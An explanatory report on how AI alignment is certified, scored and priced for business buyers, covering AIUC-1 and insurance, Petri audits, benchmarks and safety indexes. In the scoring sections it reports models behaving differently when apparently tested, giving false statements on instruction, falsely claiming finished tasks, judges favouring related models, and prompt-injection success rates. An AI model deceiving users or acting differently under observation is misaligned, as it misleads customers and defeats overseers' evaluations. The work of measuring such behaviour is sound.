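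There is also little sign so far that large buyers insist on AIUC-1. Limebear writes that software vendors "may" find questions about AIUC-1 in customers' security questionnaires. Zeltser thinks requests from buyers would be the clearest reason to get certified, but suggests that a vendor without them could still use early certification to shape the conversation about security.

### The accountants join in

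The AICPA's partnership with AIUC could change that. They announced a joint certification on 19 October 2026. Bramwell reports that they call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes the certification as combining the two existing examinations.

The arrangement suits both the accountants and AIUC. If the joint offering keeps AIUC-1's division of labour, accountants can examine the controls and leave the AI's output, which they are wary of vouching for, to AIUC. AIUC reaches vendors that already buy a SOC 2 report every year. A buyer that requires SOC 2 could ask for the combined version by adding one line to a contract.

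That would spread AIUC-1 faster than its own reputation could, perhaps before anyone knows how well the tests predict failures. Buyers can take the AICPA's name as a sign that accountants have examined the controls properly, but they learn little from it about whether a few thousand simulated attacks resemble next year's incidents.

### How insurance changes the incentive

A certifier normally gets its fee whether or not its certificate predicts anything, but an insurer that charges less for certified agents loses money if they fail as often as uncertified ones. The insurer also sees the claims, which a bank's purchasing department never would.

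Suppose, using invented numbers, that each vendor wants $1 million of cover for its agent and a claim always costs the full amount. Half of the agents are safe, with a 1% chance of causing a claim in a year, and the other half are unsafe, with a 9% chance. An insurer that can't tell them apart expects claims from 5% of agents, or $50,000 per policy. It adds 40% for running costs and profit, and charges $70,000.

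If a test passes every safe agent and one in seven unsafe ones, then in a group of seven safe and seven unsafe agents, seven safe ones and one unsafe one get the certificate. If each safe agent has a 1% chance of a claim and each unsafe one has a 9% chance, the average for the certified agents is (7 × 1% + 9%) / 8, which is 2%.

| | Chance of a claim | Expected claims | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
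| No certification exists | 5% | $50,000 | $70,000 |
| Certified agent | 2% | $20,000 | $28,000 |
| Agent that failed the test | 9% | $90,000 | $126,000 |

A certified vendor saves $42,000 a year compared with the old price, which would more than cover a $30,000 certificate even if no customer ever asked about it. This may be the arrangement's most promising feature for anyone who wants to sell evaluations, because the vendor has a reason to buy one regardless of what the bank is willing to pay.

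Suppose instead that the test is worthless and passes everyone. The insurer still charges $28,000 but now pays $50,000 in claims per policy, so it loses $22,000 on each before running costs. It loses $4.4 million a year on 200 policies. It will soon want a better test, or it will stop giving the discount.

The table also shows a drawback of accurate pricing. An unsafe vendor pays $98,000 a year less if it passes than if it fails, so the worst vendors have the most to gain from passing by any means.

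### What claims can't reveal

Insurance corrects a bad test only after claims arrive, and these policies have a short record. ElevenLabs' policy, the first of its kind for voice agents, is ten months old. With the numbers above, an insurer with ten certified agents has an 82% chance of a year without claims if the test works and a 60% chance if the test is worthless, so it would learn very little from a first year without claims. AIUC has asked the Financial Stability Board to encourage banks to record AI incidents and near misses in a common format, which would let insurers learn from more than their own claims.

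Caps and exclusions further weaken the insurer's incentive. If a policy pays at most $1 million and a failure costs $20 million, the vendor, the bank or its customers bear the other $19 million. The insurer then has good reason to fund tests for common, moderate errors but much less reason to look for rare disasters. It pays nothing for excluded harms. ElevenLabs' announcement omits its policy's cap and exclusions, so a customer would have to read the contract to learn which failures the insurer has a financial reason to prevent.

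Insurance has a more basic problem with value alignment, which is that some of the harm an agent does never becomes a claim. Suppose a bank's agent steers 10,000 customers into overdrafts that cost each of them $50 more than the alternative. The customers lose $500,000, but most never learn that a cheaper option existed, and the bank has earned the money. Unless a regulator or a lawyer steps in, nobody files a claim, so an insurer could certify that agent for years and remain very profitable. Insurance gives a certifier a reason to care about losses that somebody notices, can prove and has cover for, which describes refunds sent to the wrong people much better than it describes quiet dishonesty.

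Many agents also share a few underlying models, so they can fail together. If 200 certified agents each have a separate 2% chance of a $1 million claim, the insurer pays about $4 million in a typical year, out of $5.6 million in premiums. If all 200 run on one model, each might instead have a 1% chance of a claim from its own faults, plus a 1% chance each year that a flaw in the model causes a claim on every policy. The average risk per agent is still about 2%, so the premium looks right, but the insurer owes $200 million in the year the flaw appears.

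An insurer would probably not foresee this from its own results, because there is a 90% chance that ten years pass without such a flaw. It can limit how many policies it writes on any one model, buy reinsurance, or exclude failures of the model. Excluding them would leave vendors without cover for the failure they have the least control over.

Shared platforms create the same exposure. Customers that build on ElevenLabs' platform can inherit up to three-quarters of the required safeguards, along with any flaws in them. AIUC recommends that financial authorities track how many institutions rely on the same model or agent platform. It also warns that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can produce "correlated false confidence", which would include relying on AIUC's own standard if it became widely used.

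### One company in several roles

AIUC writes the standard, approves the auditors, helps vendors prepare, tests them and issues the certificate that gives access to insurance. Zeltser cites Zack Korman's argument that this creates a conflict of interest at every step, and compares it with credit ratings, where companies paid the agencies that rated them. The scheme's rules add to the concern because they let the vendor choose which agent to certify and which tools and data the examination covers. The vendor also chooses the auditor, which gives auditors that want repeat business some reason to be lenient.

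AIUC's founders reply that AIUC would bear losses on certified agents directly. The strength of this reply depends on how much of the loss AIUC bears. Kvist says "leading insurers" are offering the cover, which suggests that other companies' money is at risk too.

In the invented example, AIUC earns a $30,000 fee for passing an unsafe agent, ignoring the cost of the tests. Insuring that agent brings in $28,000 and costs $90,000 in expected claims, a loss of $62,000. AIUC would lose $32,000 overall if it bore that whole loss, but it would profit from passing the agent if it bore less than about 48% of it. An intermediary that earns a commission and leaves others to pay the claims could bear much less than that, although insurers would eventually stop working with an intermediary whose certificates cost them money. The founders' argument would be much easier to judge if AIUC published its share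 of the losses and the number of applicants that fail.

AIUC discloses its commercial interest to the Financial Stability Board and says certification shouldn't imply a guarantee of safety. It also recommends that banks check for themselves how an agent is set up in their systems, so a bank would still need its own overdraft test.

### Two schemes closer to values

IEEE CertifAIEd and the Swiss Digital Trust Label focus more on ethical questions. The scheme from the IEEE, an international association of engineers, covers transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. An assessor trained in the scheme decides which criteria apply to a particular AI product, the supplier gathers evidence for each, and a certifier reviews the result. For the bank's agent, the assessor might ask whether some groups of customers get worse advice than others, and whether the bank could explain a refusal.

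The Swiss Digital Initiative, a foundation based in Geneva, designed its label for digital services in general, including those without AI. An outside auditor checks a service against criteria for security, data protection, reliability and fair user interaction. Fair user interaction is the area closest to values, and covers matters such as whether users know that an algorithm is making a decision about them. The foundation meant the label for ordinary users, who would see it on a website or app, whereas AIUC-1 is for corporate buyers.

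Both schemes address questions that a security audit does not cover, but they rely more on documents and an assessor's judgement than on thousands of attempts to make a system misbehave. A supplier could explain clearly how its agent recommends overdrafts and treat every group of customers alike, yet the agent could still recommend too many. Unlike AIUC-1, neither scheme gives certificate holders a built-in route to insurance, so a supplier has to recover the cost of certification through reputation or sales.

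It is hard to find reliable figures for the current price of either scheme or the number of certificates issued. Without them, nobody can say whether suppliers have not taken up ethics certification because they have never heard of it, because of the cost, or because customers don't ask for it.

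## How alignment scores are produced and what they can show

The bank could ask for a single number that summarises how honest, fair and careful its agent is. To produce one, an evaluator has to choose which values to test, write test scenarios, run the model through them, judge what it did and combine the results. Each step involves decisions that can change which model ranks first, so two competent, honest evaluators can rank the same models differently.

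### From values to scenarios

"Honesty" is too vague to test, so the evaluator breaks it into behaviours that someone could recognise in a transcript. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, scores them on several dozen behaviours. One is "important omissions", which means failing to mention facts the user would clearly find important. Another is going along with instructions to deceive a user. If the bank's agent didn't mention a cheaper alternative to an overdraft, it could do badly on the second measure if the vendor had told it to keep quiet, and on the first if not.

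The simplest scenarios are fixed prompts that each get one answer. They are cheap to run, and every model gets the same ones. But an agent that behaves well in its first reply may behave badly after ten minutes of argument, so evaluators now also use one model to test another in longer conversations. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes how this works in Petri, a free tool that Anthropic launched in October 2025. A person writes a short description of a situation, called a seed. An auditor model invents a user, writes the target model's instructions, simulates any tools and continues the conversation for up to 30 turns by default. If the target resists, the auditor can return to an earlier point and try something else. A judge model then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on each behaviour and cites the messages that justify the score.

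A seed for the bank might read: "A customer who is short of money until payday asks about an overdraft. The bank also offers a cheaper loan, but its instructions favour overdrafts." With the related tool Bloom, the bank could describe the behaviour it was worried about instead of writing a seed, and Bloom would generate scenarios. Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* lists more than 20 ready-made behaviours, including political bias and sycophancy (excessive flattery or agreement).

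The evaluator also has to decide exactly what to test. Anthropic sells one model under two names, Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1, with different safeguards. Fable's safeguards route some risky requests to older models, which answer some that the newer model would have refused. As a result, Fable with its safeguards scored slightly worse on alignment than the underlying model. The invented user can also affect results. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that researchers at the non-profit Transluce gave models the same tasks while varying who appeared to be asking. The models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI company, although the effects were small on average.

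### What the judge gets wrong

Reading thousands of transcripts takes people a long time, so models do most of the judging. Suppose a judge model catches 90% of the conversations in which an agent misbehaves, but also wrongly flags 2% of the good ones. If the agent really misbehaves in a share p of conversations, the judge will report

0.9p + 0.02(1 − p).

When an agent misbehaves in 10% of conversations, the judge flags 10.8%, which is close to the true rate. But when the true rate is 1%, the judge flags about 2.9%, and when it is 0.5%, the judge flags about 2.4%. At these low rates, an agent that misbehaves twice as often as another looks only about a fifth worse. Running more conversations won't fix this, because the judge will keep making the same mistakes. The evaluator can have people reread a sample and use their findings to correct the reported rate, but when misbehaviour is rare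 the sample has to be large.

A judge model may also be too lenient towards models related to it. Anthropic used Mythos 5 to help run the tests and to judge the results when it audited that model's successor, Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also checks whether its models judge a transcript more leniently when told that Claude wrote it. Mythos 5.1 showed a slight bias of this kind, the first model to do so since Claude Opus 4.7. It wasn't the judge in its own audit, but the bias would matter if Anthropic used it to judge later models. An outside evaluator could reduce the problem by using judges from several developers and publishing how often they disagree.

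### How the weights can pick the winner

The usual way to combine sub-scores is a weighted average,

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ,

where each x is a model's score on one value, each w is the weight on that value, and the weights add up to 1. Here are two invented models with two sets of weights:

| | Refuses harmful requests | Honesty | Fairness | Total, equal weights | Total, weights of 60%, 20% and 20% |
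|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95 | 70 | 80 | 81.7 | 87 |
| Model B | 80 | 90 | 85 | 85 | 83 |

Model B scores higher with equal weights, and model A scores higher when refusing harmful requests counts for 60%. If honesty and fairness share the remaining weight equally, A leads whenever refusal counts for more than about 45%. The correct weight can't be determined by experiment. A bank that wants honest advice for its customers has reason to prefer B, while a developer worried about criminal use might prefer A.

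The bank could avoid some of this by asking for the sub-scores and setting a minimum for each. If it required at least 85 for honesty, A would fail regardless of the weights.

EuroSafeAI's *Safe AI Certificate for Europe and Humanity* (2026) grades 17 models on human rights, democracy, historical accuracy and avoidance of socially harmful actions. This is about as close as any published score comes to certifying values. The top five models' totals match a plain average of three sub-scores. All five models have 100 on one of these, which raises their totals without distinguishing between them. Two points separate the top model's A (81) from the next model's B (79). EuroSafeAI describes the data as preliminary.

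### How much of a lead is luck

A test uses only a sample of the situations an agent could face, and another sample would give a slightly different score. For a pass rate p on n independent items, the standard error, which measures the typical size of this variation, is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

If a model passes 90% of 400 items, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/400) = 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from roughly 87% to 93%.

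Suppose a rival passes 92% of a separate set of 400 items. The difference between the two scores has its own standard error, about 2 points, so the rival's two-point lead could easily be luck. Each model would need almost 1,600 items before a lead of that size passed the conventional test for statistical significance. (Giving both models the same items can help, because an item that both pass or both fail says nothing about which is better.)

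For a weighted average of separate tests, the standard error is

SE(S) = √(w₁²SE₁² + w₂²SE₂² + … + wₖ²SEₖ²).

Suppose models A and B were each tested on 400 separate items per value. B leads by 2.2 standard errors with equal weights, but A leads by 2.6 with the 60/20/20 weights. Both leads are statistically significant, and more testing would strengthen the evidence for both. A bank could therefore receive two statistically sound reports that recommend different models.

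The formula also assumes that the items are independent, which they often aren't. Anthropic gave its models 61 malicious coding requests and ran each one ten times. Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% and Claude Opus 5 refused 83.6%. If all 610 runs were independent, the gap would be about 3.5 standard errors. But if a model always reacted the same way to the same request, the repeats would add no information, and with 61 items the gap would be about 1.1 standard errors. The real figure is probably between the two. Anthropic marks the best scores in its table but warns that the marks don't account for the margin of error.

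### Scores that developers give their own models

Anthropic publishes an unusually detailed account of how it scores its own models in each release's system card. For its automated behavioural audit of Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, it used a largely handwritten list of about 2,100 scenarios and ran about 4,100 sessions per model. The judge scored every session on every behaviour that could apply, so it checked even a conversation about personal finance for political propaganda. This lowers the average score for many bad behaviours. Anthropic therefore says the scores are useful mainly for comparing models and are often hard to interpret on their own. For example, a score of 1.5 out of 10 for deception doesn't mean that the model deceives 15% of users.

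Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour, but better than Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Its honesty results would confuse a buyer who wanted one number. In the audit, it was somewhat more honest than earlier models and less likely to claim falsely that it had finished a task. In other tests, it was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, and more likely to follow instructions to say things it knew were false if it judged the harm to be low. This last result matters most to the bank, because the vendor writes the agent's instructions and may consider a misleading remark about overdrafts harmless.

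Anthropic lists several limitations of the audit. Most sessions are in English, very long conversations get less coverage, and an investigator model has to play any other AI agents. Some behaviours are also too rare to measure in any feasible number of sessions. Outside evaluators, not these internal tests, caught some recent incidents in which Claude models went beyond the limits of a test. In a later statement on cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that it remains difficult to reliably find the most concerning behaviours before release.

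Anthropic designs, pays for, runs and publishes this audit. Outsiders can check the reasoning in the card but can't reproduce the scores, because some sessions use the company's internal code and some use a version of Mythos 5 with its safety training reduced.

They can run Petri, though. Anthropic described the first release, with 111 scenarios, as "very provisional". Its own Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall score in that release, slightly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5. *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios in January. With the third version, Anthropic handed development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that the industry would see the results as neutral. The UK's AI Security Institute uses Petri as a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research, and its staff now help develop the tool.

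Petri currently has more than 170 seeds and 38 behaviours to score. A full run takes a few hours and, according to Meridian Labs, costs a "non-trivial" amount in model fees, which a bank or its vendor could presumably afford. But users choose the auditor model, the judge and the seeds, so a "Petri score" means little without those details. If one vendor used a lenient judge and another used a strict one, differences between their scores would reflect the judges as well as the agents.

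### Benchmarks that outsiders run

MLCommons, an industry consortium, publishes AILuminate, a set of tests that comes with grades. MLCommons gives a chat system 12,000 private prompts in each language, covering twelve kinds of hazard, and a group of specially trained models decides which answers break its rules. Developers can practise on another 12,000 public prompts. Except for the top grade, the result depends on how often the system breaks the rules compared with a reference:

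| Grade | Share of answers that break the rules |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Less than 0.1% |
| Very Good | Less than half the reference rate |
| Good | Between half and 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference rate |

Buyers can understand five grades more easily than several dozen averages, but a relative grade can change even if the system stays the same. If the reference breaks the rules in 2% of its answers, a system that breaks them in 0.9% is graded Very Good. If MLCommons later adopts a better reference that breaks them in 1%, the same system drops to Good. A buyer therefore needs to know which version of the test produced the grade.

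Several leading models earned ratings of Good or Very Good, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). All the models tested did worse against jailbreaks. MLCommons has a separate draft jailbreak test, but buyers can't use it to choose a supplier because the results omit the models' names.

AILuminate tests one prompt and one answer at a time, and it leaves out bias because measuring it requires longer interactions. A bank using the benchmark would learn whether a model helps with crimes or gives dangerous advice, but not whether it steers customers towards overdrafts over several messages. MLCommons also warns on its results pages that judging subjective criteria automatically adds noise.

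MLCommons (2026) announced an assurance programme based on the benchmark in February, with backing from KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm. It plans to offer practice tests during development, official tests with verified results, and a simple risk label for purchasing decisions. Google and Microsoft have an interest in the label's design because they sell AI systems it could cover. Their support still suggests that some large sellers expect customers to look for a label, although MLCommons is promoting the programme as a way to assess reliability and risk rather than values.

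HELM Safety, from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models, is easier for outsiders to repeat. The centre released it in November 2024 and initially tested 24 models. It combines five existing benchmarks, which cover violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception. One of them checks whether a model refuses harmless requests, so a model can't get a perfect score by refusing everything. Two models from different developers judge most of the answers, and the headline score is an average across the benchmarks. Anyone can download the code and prompts and rerun the tests, but developers can also train on them. Most of the prompts are single requests, so HELM Safety has much the same gap as AILuminate in assessing a customer-service agent.

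### Grading the company instead of the model

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades developers instead of models. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. The institute's staff collected public documents and survey answers up to 3 June 2026, and seven volunteer experts graded each area using whatever weights they thought right. The institute averaged their individual grades, which it keeps confidential.

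Future of Life Institute published these overall results in July:

| Company | Score (4.3 is an A+) | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F |

The gap between Anthropic and Mistral is far too large for one harsh reviewer to explain, but some of the letter grades are less certain. OpenAI fell from C+ to C with a score of 2.28, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. If one of the seven reviewers had graded it one step higher throughout, its average would have risen by about 0.04 and it would have kept its C+. The institute doesn't publish a margin of error or the individual grades, so readers can't tell how much the reviewers disagreed.

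A bank can learn from the Index whether a developer publishes its test results or has a credible safety plan, but not how a vendor's agent will treat a customer. Of the 37 indicators, nine concern current harms and ten concern sharing information. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns that the scores don't certify how safely individual models perform in production.

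### When a safety score mostly measures capability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart, Khoja and colleagues, 2024) reports a more basic problem with many safety benchmarks. The researchers combined many models' results on standard capability tests, such as mathematics and general knowledge, into one capability score per model, weighting the tests to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. They then checked how closely results on each safety benchmark followed that score.

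"Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?" found that scores on many safety benchmarks closely followed models' general capability, including a popular test of truthfulness and one of ethical knowledge. A developer could therefore train a larger model and advertise its higher "safety" scores without doing any safety work. The paper's term for this is safetywashing. Tests of bias and sycophancy had much weaker links to capability, and more capable models did worse on a test that rewards them for lacking dangerous knowledge.

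If an alignment score mostly reflects a model's capability, a buyer such as a bank would be paying for information it could get free from an ordinary leaderboard. An evaluator could address this by publishing the correlation between its score and capability, or by comparing only models of similar capability.

Newer results suggest that some current measures don't simply rise with capability. Anthropic's overall audit score got slightly worse between Opus 5 in July and Mythos 5.1 in September. In a coding test of prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, attacks succeeded on 9.3% of attempts against Fable 5.1 and 0.3% against Sonnet 5, a model from Anthropic's cheaper mid-range line. That comparison covers one company and one kind of attack, so it can't show that the 2024 problem has gone away, but a score that only measured capability would be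 unlikely to rank Sonnet 5 above Fable 5.1.

Stanford HAI also reports that training methods meant to improve one aspect of responsible AI, such as safety, fairness or privacy, consistently made others worse. If this holds for commercial models, a developer may have to accept a lower score on one value to raise its score on another. The weight given to each value would then affect both how developers train models and how buyers rank them.

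### Telling a standard from a marketing signal

A bank can rely on a score more if its producer can't quietly change the test after seeing the results. Six checks help:

- **Fixed public method:** the producer publishes the values, rules for judging and weights before testing.
- **Version control:** each result carries the version of the test, and old results stay available.
- **Hidden items:** developers can't see the exact questions, which makes it harder to train a model to pass them.
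- **Independent repetition:** someone else can run the test and get a similar answer.
- **Stated error:** the score comes with a margin of error.
- **Consequence for failing:** a bad result costs the company something specific, such as a certificate or a sale.

| | Fixed public method | Version control | Hidden items | Independent repetition | Stated error | Consequence for failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
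| Anthropic's audit | Partly; it changes between releases | Partly; dated cards compare several models | From outsiders, but not from Anthropic | No | Yes, 95% intervals | No pass mark |
| Petri and Bloom | Public, but users choose the settings | Yes | No | Yes | Left to the user | None |
| AILuminate | Yes | Yes | Yes, 12,000 per language | Practice prompts only | Describes sources of noise | A lower grade |
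| HELM Safety | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Not in the headline score | A lower rank |
| AI Safety Index | Indicators public, weights up to reviewers | Dated editions | Not applicable | Not with the same reviewers | No | Bad publicity |

Keeping test questions hidden conflicts with letting others repeat the test independently, because anyone who can rerun the whole test can also see the questions. As a compromise, AILuminate publishes half its prompts and keeps the other half private. A second evaluator could also run the private half under a confidentiality agreement.

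Failing any of the five has no strong consequence. The Future of Life Institute hopes that visible, comparable grades will pressure companies through their reputations. But it also reports that the four companies with its highest grades, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, have weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models approached certain danger levels. Bad grades may still have some influence, but they evidently didn't prevent this. Failing AIUC-1 has a firmer consequence, because the vendor doesn't get the certificate or the insurance attached to it.

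Even a score that passed all six checks could measure the wrong thing. Papakonstantinou and colleagues distinguish outputs, such as refusal rates in a test, from outcomes, the effects on people once a system is in use. The bank's honesty score is an output, while the outcome is how many customers end up with an overdraft they didn't need. The bank could measure that from its own records.

### Scores in advertising and contracts

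Developers already use these scores to help sell models. In the launch announcement for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic included a chart of overall misaligned behaviour alongside scientific results and comments from early customers. It described the level as low and similar to that of the earlier Opus 4.8. In July, Anthropic called Opus 5 its "most aligned model to date" on its automated audit. The company deserves some credit for reporting that its September model did slightly worse, since a score that always improved would look more like advertising. But readers still have to trust its account of a test they can't repeat. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises the company's November system card for not estimating how much the model's awareness of being tested changed its behaviour.

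No buyer is publicly known to have written a minimum alignment score into a contract. Most contracts are confidential, so some could include one, but even the advice to buyers doesn't recommend it. The law firm Baker Botts tells companies to consider developers' statements about alignment when they check a supplier. It suggests asking whether an outside evaluator has tested the model and whether the results are public, and it mentions AILuminate as a common benchmark. MLCommons likewise encourages buyers to refer to its benchmarks and labels when they assess vendors. In both cases, buyers would use the score to question vendors before the purchase, and the vendor would owe nothing if the score fell later.

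A contract could go further and require the bank's agent to pass at least 90% of 400 honesty scenarios every quarter, on a named version of the test, with a named judge and the vendor's actual instructions in place. Sampling error would then cost the bank or the vendor money. An agent whose true rate of honest behavior in such scenarios is 92% would fail a given test about 6% of the time and have roughly a 22% chance of failing at least once in a year. An agent whose true rate is 88% would pass a given test about 12% of the time. With 1,600 scenarios, the chance of either mistake on a single test falls below 1%, so the bank and the vendor would have to decide whether the lower risk is worth the cost of running four times as many scenarios.

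## Evidence on whether business buyers pay for alignment

A bank that is choosing between a certified agent and an otherwise identical uncertified one can estimate the most it should pay for the certified one, over and above the other's price:

V = (p₀ − p₁)L + C + G

Here p₀ is the chance of a serious incident in a year with the uncertified agent, p₁ is the chance with the certified one, and L is the loss that the bank itself would bear. C is the cost of the checks that the bank can skip because of the certificate. G is any other gain, such as extra sales or cheaper insurance. (If an insurer would pay for the incident, the bank should count the lower premium in G and leave the insured loss out of L. Otherwise it counts the same benefit twice.)

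Suppose the certified agent has a 3% chance of an incident instead of 4%, and an incident would cost the bank $2 million. The lower risk is worth 0.01 × $2 million, or $20,000 a year. If the certificate also saves the bank $15,000 in its own testing costs, the bank should pay up to $35,000 more for the certified agent.

This sum excludes harm to outsiders. If the same incident would also cost customers $5 million they could never recover, the lower risk would be worth $70,000 to the bank and its customers together, but the bank would still count only $20,000. A law that made the bank compensate those customers would raise L to $7 million and the bank's maximum price to $85,000, even if the agent and the certificate stayed the same.

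The bank saves on checks only if its risk committee, auditors and regulators accept the certificate in place of the bank's own tests, but they may accept one that is wrong.

| Certificate | Lower risk | Checks saved | Other gains | Most the bank should pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and accepted | $20,000 | $15,000 | 0 | $35,000 |
| Accurate, but nobody accepts it | $20,000 | 0 | 0 | $20,000 |
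| Worthless, but accepted | 0 | $15,000 | 0 | $15,000 |
| Accurate and accepted, but ends $500,000 of overdraft income | $20,000 | $15,000 | −$500,000 | Nothing |

Buyers could therefore prefer a lax but familiar scheme to a rigorous new one. If nobody accepts the new scheme yet, and the bank thinks there is only an even chance that it works, the bank should pay $10,000 for the new certificate and $15,000 for the familiar one.

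The last row is the overdraft example again, in which the bank earns $500,000 from customers who had a cheaper option. If the bank thought it had a 5% chance of being caught, the penalty would have to be more than about $9 million for the honest agent to be worth having on financial grounds alone.

### What people say they would pay

Most recent studies of what people would pay for trustworthy AI survey individuals rather than companies. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) asked people about AI agents for work and everyday life. The median amount they would pay was highest for help at work, at $8.99 a month. People who trusted AI more had 1.52 times the odds of being willing to pay a monthly fee, which would, for example, raise the share willing to pay from 50% to about 60%. But among those willing to pay, there was no reliable link between trust and the amount. If companies behave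 the same way, evidence of good values might help a vendor win customers without letting it charge them more.

An experiment on privacy found people more willing to pay for protection. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), participants bid for a label guaranteeing that an AI service would not leak their data. The average bid was close to the theoretically optimal amount, and people who chose to use the personalised service tended to bid more. However, *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* suggests that the guarantee may explain the high bids, because real labels rarely remove all uncertainty. An alignment certificate cannot guarantee that an AI system will behave well. The participants also bore the cost of a leak themselves, whereas if a bank uses a dishonest AI agent, much of the cost falls on its customers.

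Labels may also help some sellers more than others. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) discusses earlier research in which trust labels raised users' trust in AI. One interpretation it discusses is that labels work best for moderately trustworthy systems. If so, a developer with an excellent reputation might gain little from a certificate. Even when a label raises trust, a user may still buy the cheapest product.

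A discrete choice experiment would come closer to measuring a price. Researchers show people pairs of products that differ in several features and infer from many choices how much each feature matters. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) uses this method to study which ethical principles users care about. With price as one of the features, the method also gives a willingness to pay:

WTP = −b(honesty) / b(price)

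Each b measures how much a feature changes a product's appeal. If passing an honesty test adds 0.6 to an agent's appeal and each extra $1,000 of price subtracts 0.03, passing is worth 0.6/0.03 = 20 increments of $1,000, or $20,000. Nobody appears to have published an experiment like this with corporate purchasing managers. Unlike ordinary surveys, it would show how much they value honesty separately from security and accuracy.

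*Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), includes an online survey of 1,347 business leaders in seven industries. The survey covered their understanding of AI assurance, not what they would pay for it. DSIT commissioned the survey and wants the assurance industry to grow. Only 44% of respondents felt comfortable demonstrating that their AI systems complied with existing rules. Almost all (98%) were familiar with risk assessments and 62% with bias audits, but only 35% knew of red teaming, the most informative method for learning how an agent behaves under pressure. Awareness of red teaming may have changed since then, as far more companies now use AI agents.

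### A 67% figure without a source

According to Monetizely's *AI Safety Pricing* (2025), a 2023 Deloitte survey found that 67% of corporate customers were willing to pay 10–20% more for "robust safety guarantees and alignment documentation". The article doesn't give the survey's title or link to it, and Monetizely sells advice on pricing software.

No primary source for the figure is known. Deloitte's *Many Executives Uncertain if Their Organizations Have Ethical Standards for Generative AI* (2023) reported that 56% of survey respondents didn't know or weren't sure whether their organisation had such standards. In late 2023, Deloitte also surveyed more than 2,800 directors and executives about adopting generative AI. Neither survey is known to have included a question about a premium for alignment. Deloitte may have published the figure somewhere obscure, but the figure shouldn't count as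 evidence until someone produces the survey behind it.

A premium of 10–20% isn't absurd. On a $200,000 contract it would be $20,000 to $40,000, and the bank's maximum in the earlier example was $35,000. But even a genuine survey with this wording wouldn't show what companies were paying for. A safety guarantee could mean that the vendor pays when something goes wrong, and a buyer might value that highly while caring little about the alignment documentation.

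### What companies spend on assurance

Actual spending is better evidence than survey answers. DSIT estimated in 2024 that 524 firms supplied AI assurance in the UK and together generated £1.01 billion in gross value added. This is the value of their output minus the goods and services they bought to produce it, so it isn't the same as sales.

Little of this is likely to be payment for certified values. The suppliers sell advice, training, help with procedures and technical tools for testing AI. In 2024 the UK had no fully active certification schemes for AI assurance. Only 84 of the 524 firms specialised in AI assurance, and they accounted for £0.36 billion of the total. The largest group was 225 AI developers, which both buy and supply assurance. By comparison, the UK's cybersecurity assurance industry is worth nearly £4 billion, according to the same report.

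The government's forecasts depend heavily on their assumptions. In its first report, DSIT projected that the market could reach £6.53 billion by 2035 if it kept growing at roughly its recent rate, which works out at about 18% a year from 2024. DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) raised the possible figure to £18.8 billion if the country removed barriers to AI adoption, which would require growth of about 30% a year. Neither forecast shows how much of this money would be spent on testing values.

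DSIT thinks demand is below its potential, and estimated that customers might spend £1.08 billion to £5.05 billion more than suppliers' turnover. It thinks this is mainly because companies that use AI don't fully understand the risks, the rules that apply to them or what assurance could do for them. It also thinks consumers worry about a narrow range of harms, so companies can't learn from their purchases which other risks to reduce.

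Another possible explanation, based on the formula, is that some companies understand the risks but don't expect to bear the losses. DSIT's economic analysis found that most customers currently buy assurance to protect their reputations. DSIT reads this as a failure to appreciate the other benefits, but a well-informed company would do the same if it expected its main losses to come from bad publicity. Better information would help a company that underestimates its own losses, but it wouldn't make a bank pay to prevent losses that fall on its customers.

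Buyers may also decline to pay for a certificate because nobody vouches for the certifier's quality. The law firm Burges Salmon notes in *Trusted third party AI assurance DSIT roadmap* that UKAS, the UK's national accreditation body, didn't accredit existing AI assurance certifications. According to Wiggin (2025), another law firm, the government judged the market too young to set general requirements for certifying assurance companies, and chose to develop the profession first.

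The government has since backed the roadmap with an £11 million fund for new assurance methods (*UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund*, 2026) and a consortium meant to build trust in AI, launched in June (Computer Weekly, *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium*, 2026). The trade body techUK, which leads the consortium's industry advisory group, writes in *DSIT's AI assurance roadmap takes its next step* that investors now require assurance evidence and that purchasing teams are starting to treat AI governance as a contractual obligation. techUK has an interest in reporting growing demand, but if it is right, that demand takes the form of requirements rather than higher prices.

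### A price premium or a pass mark

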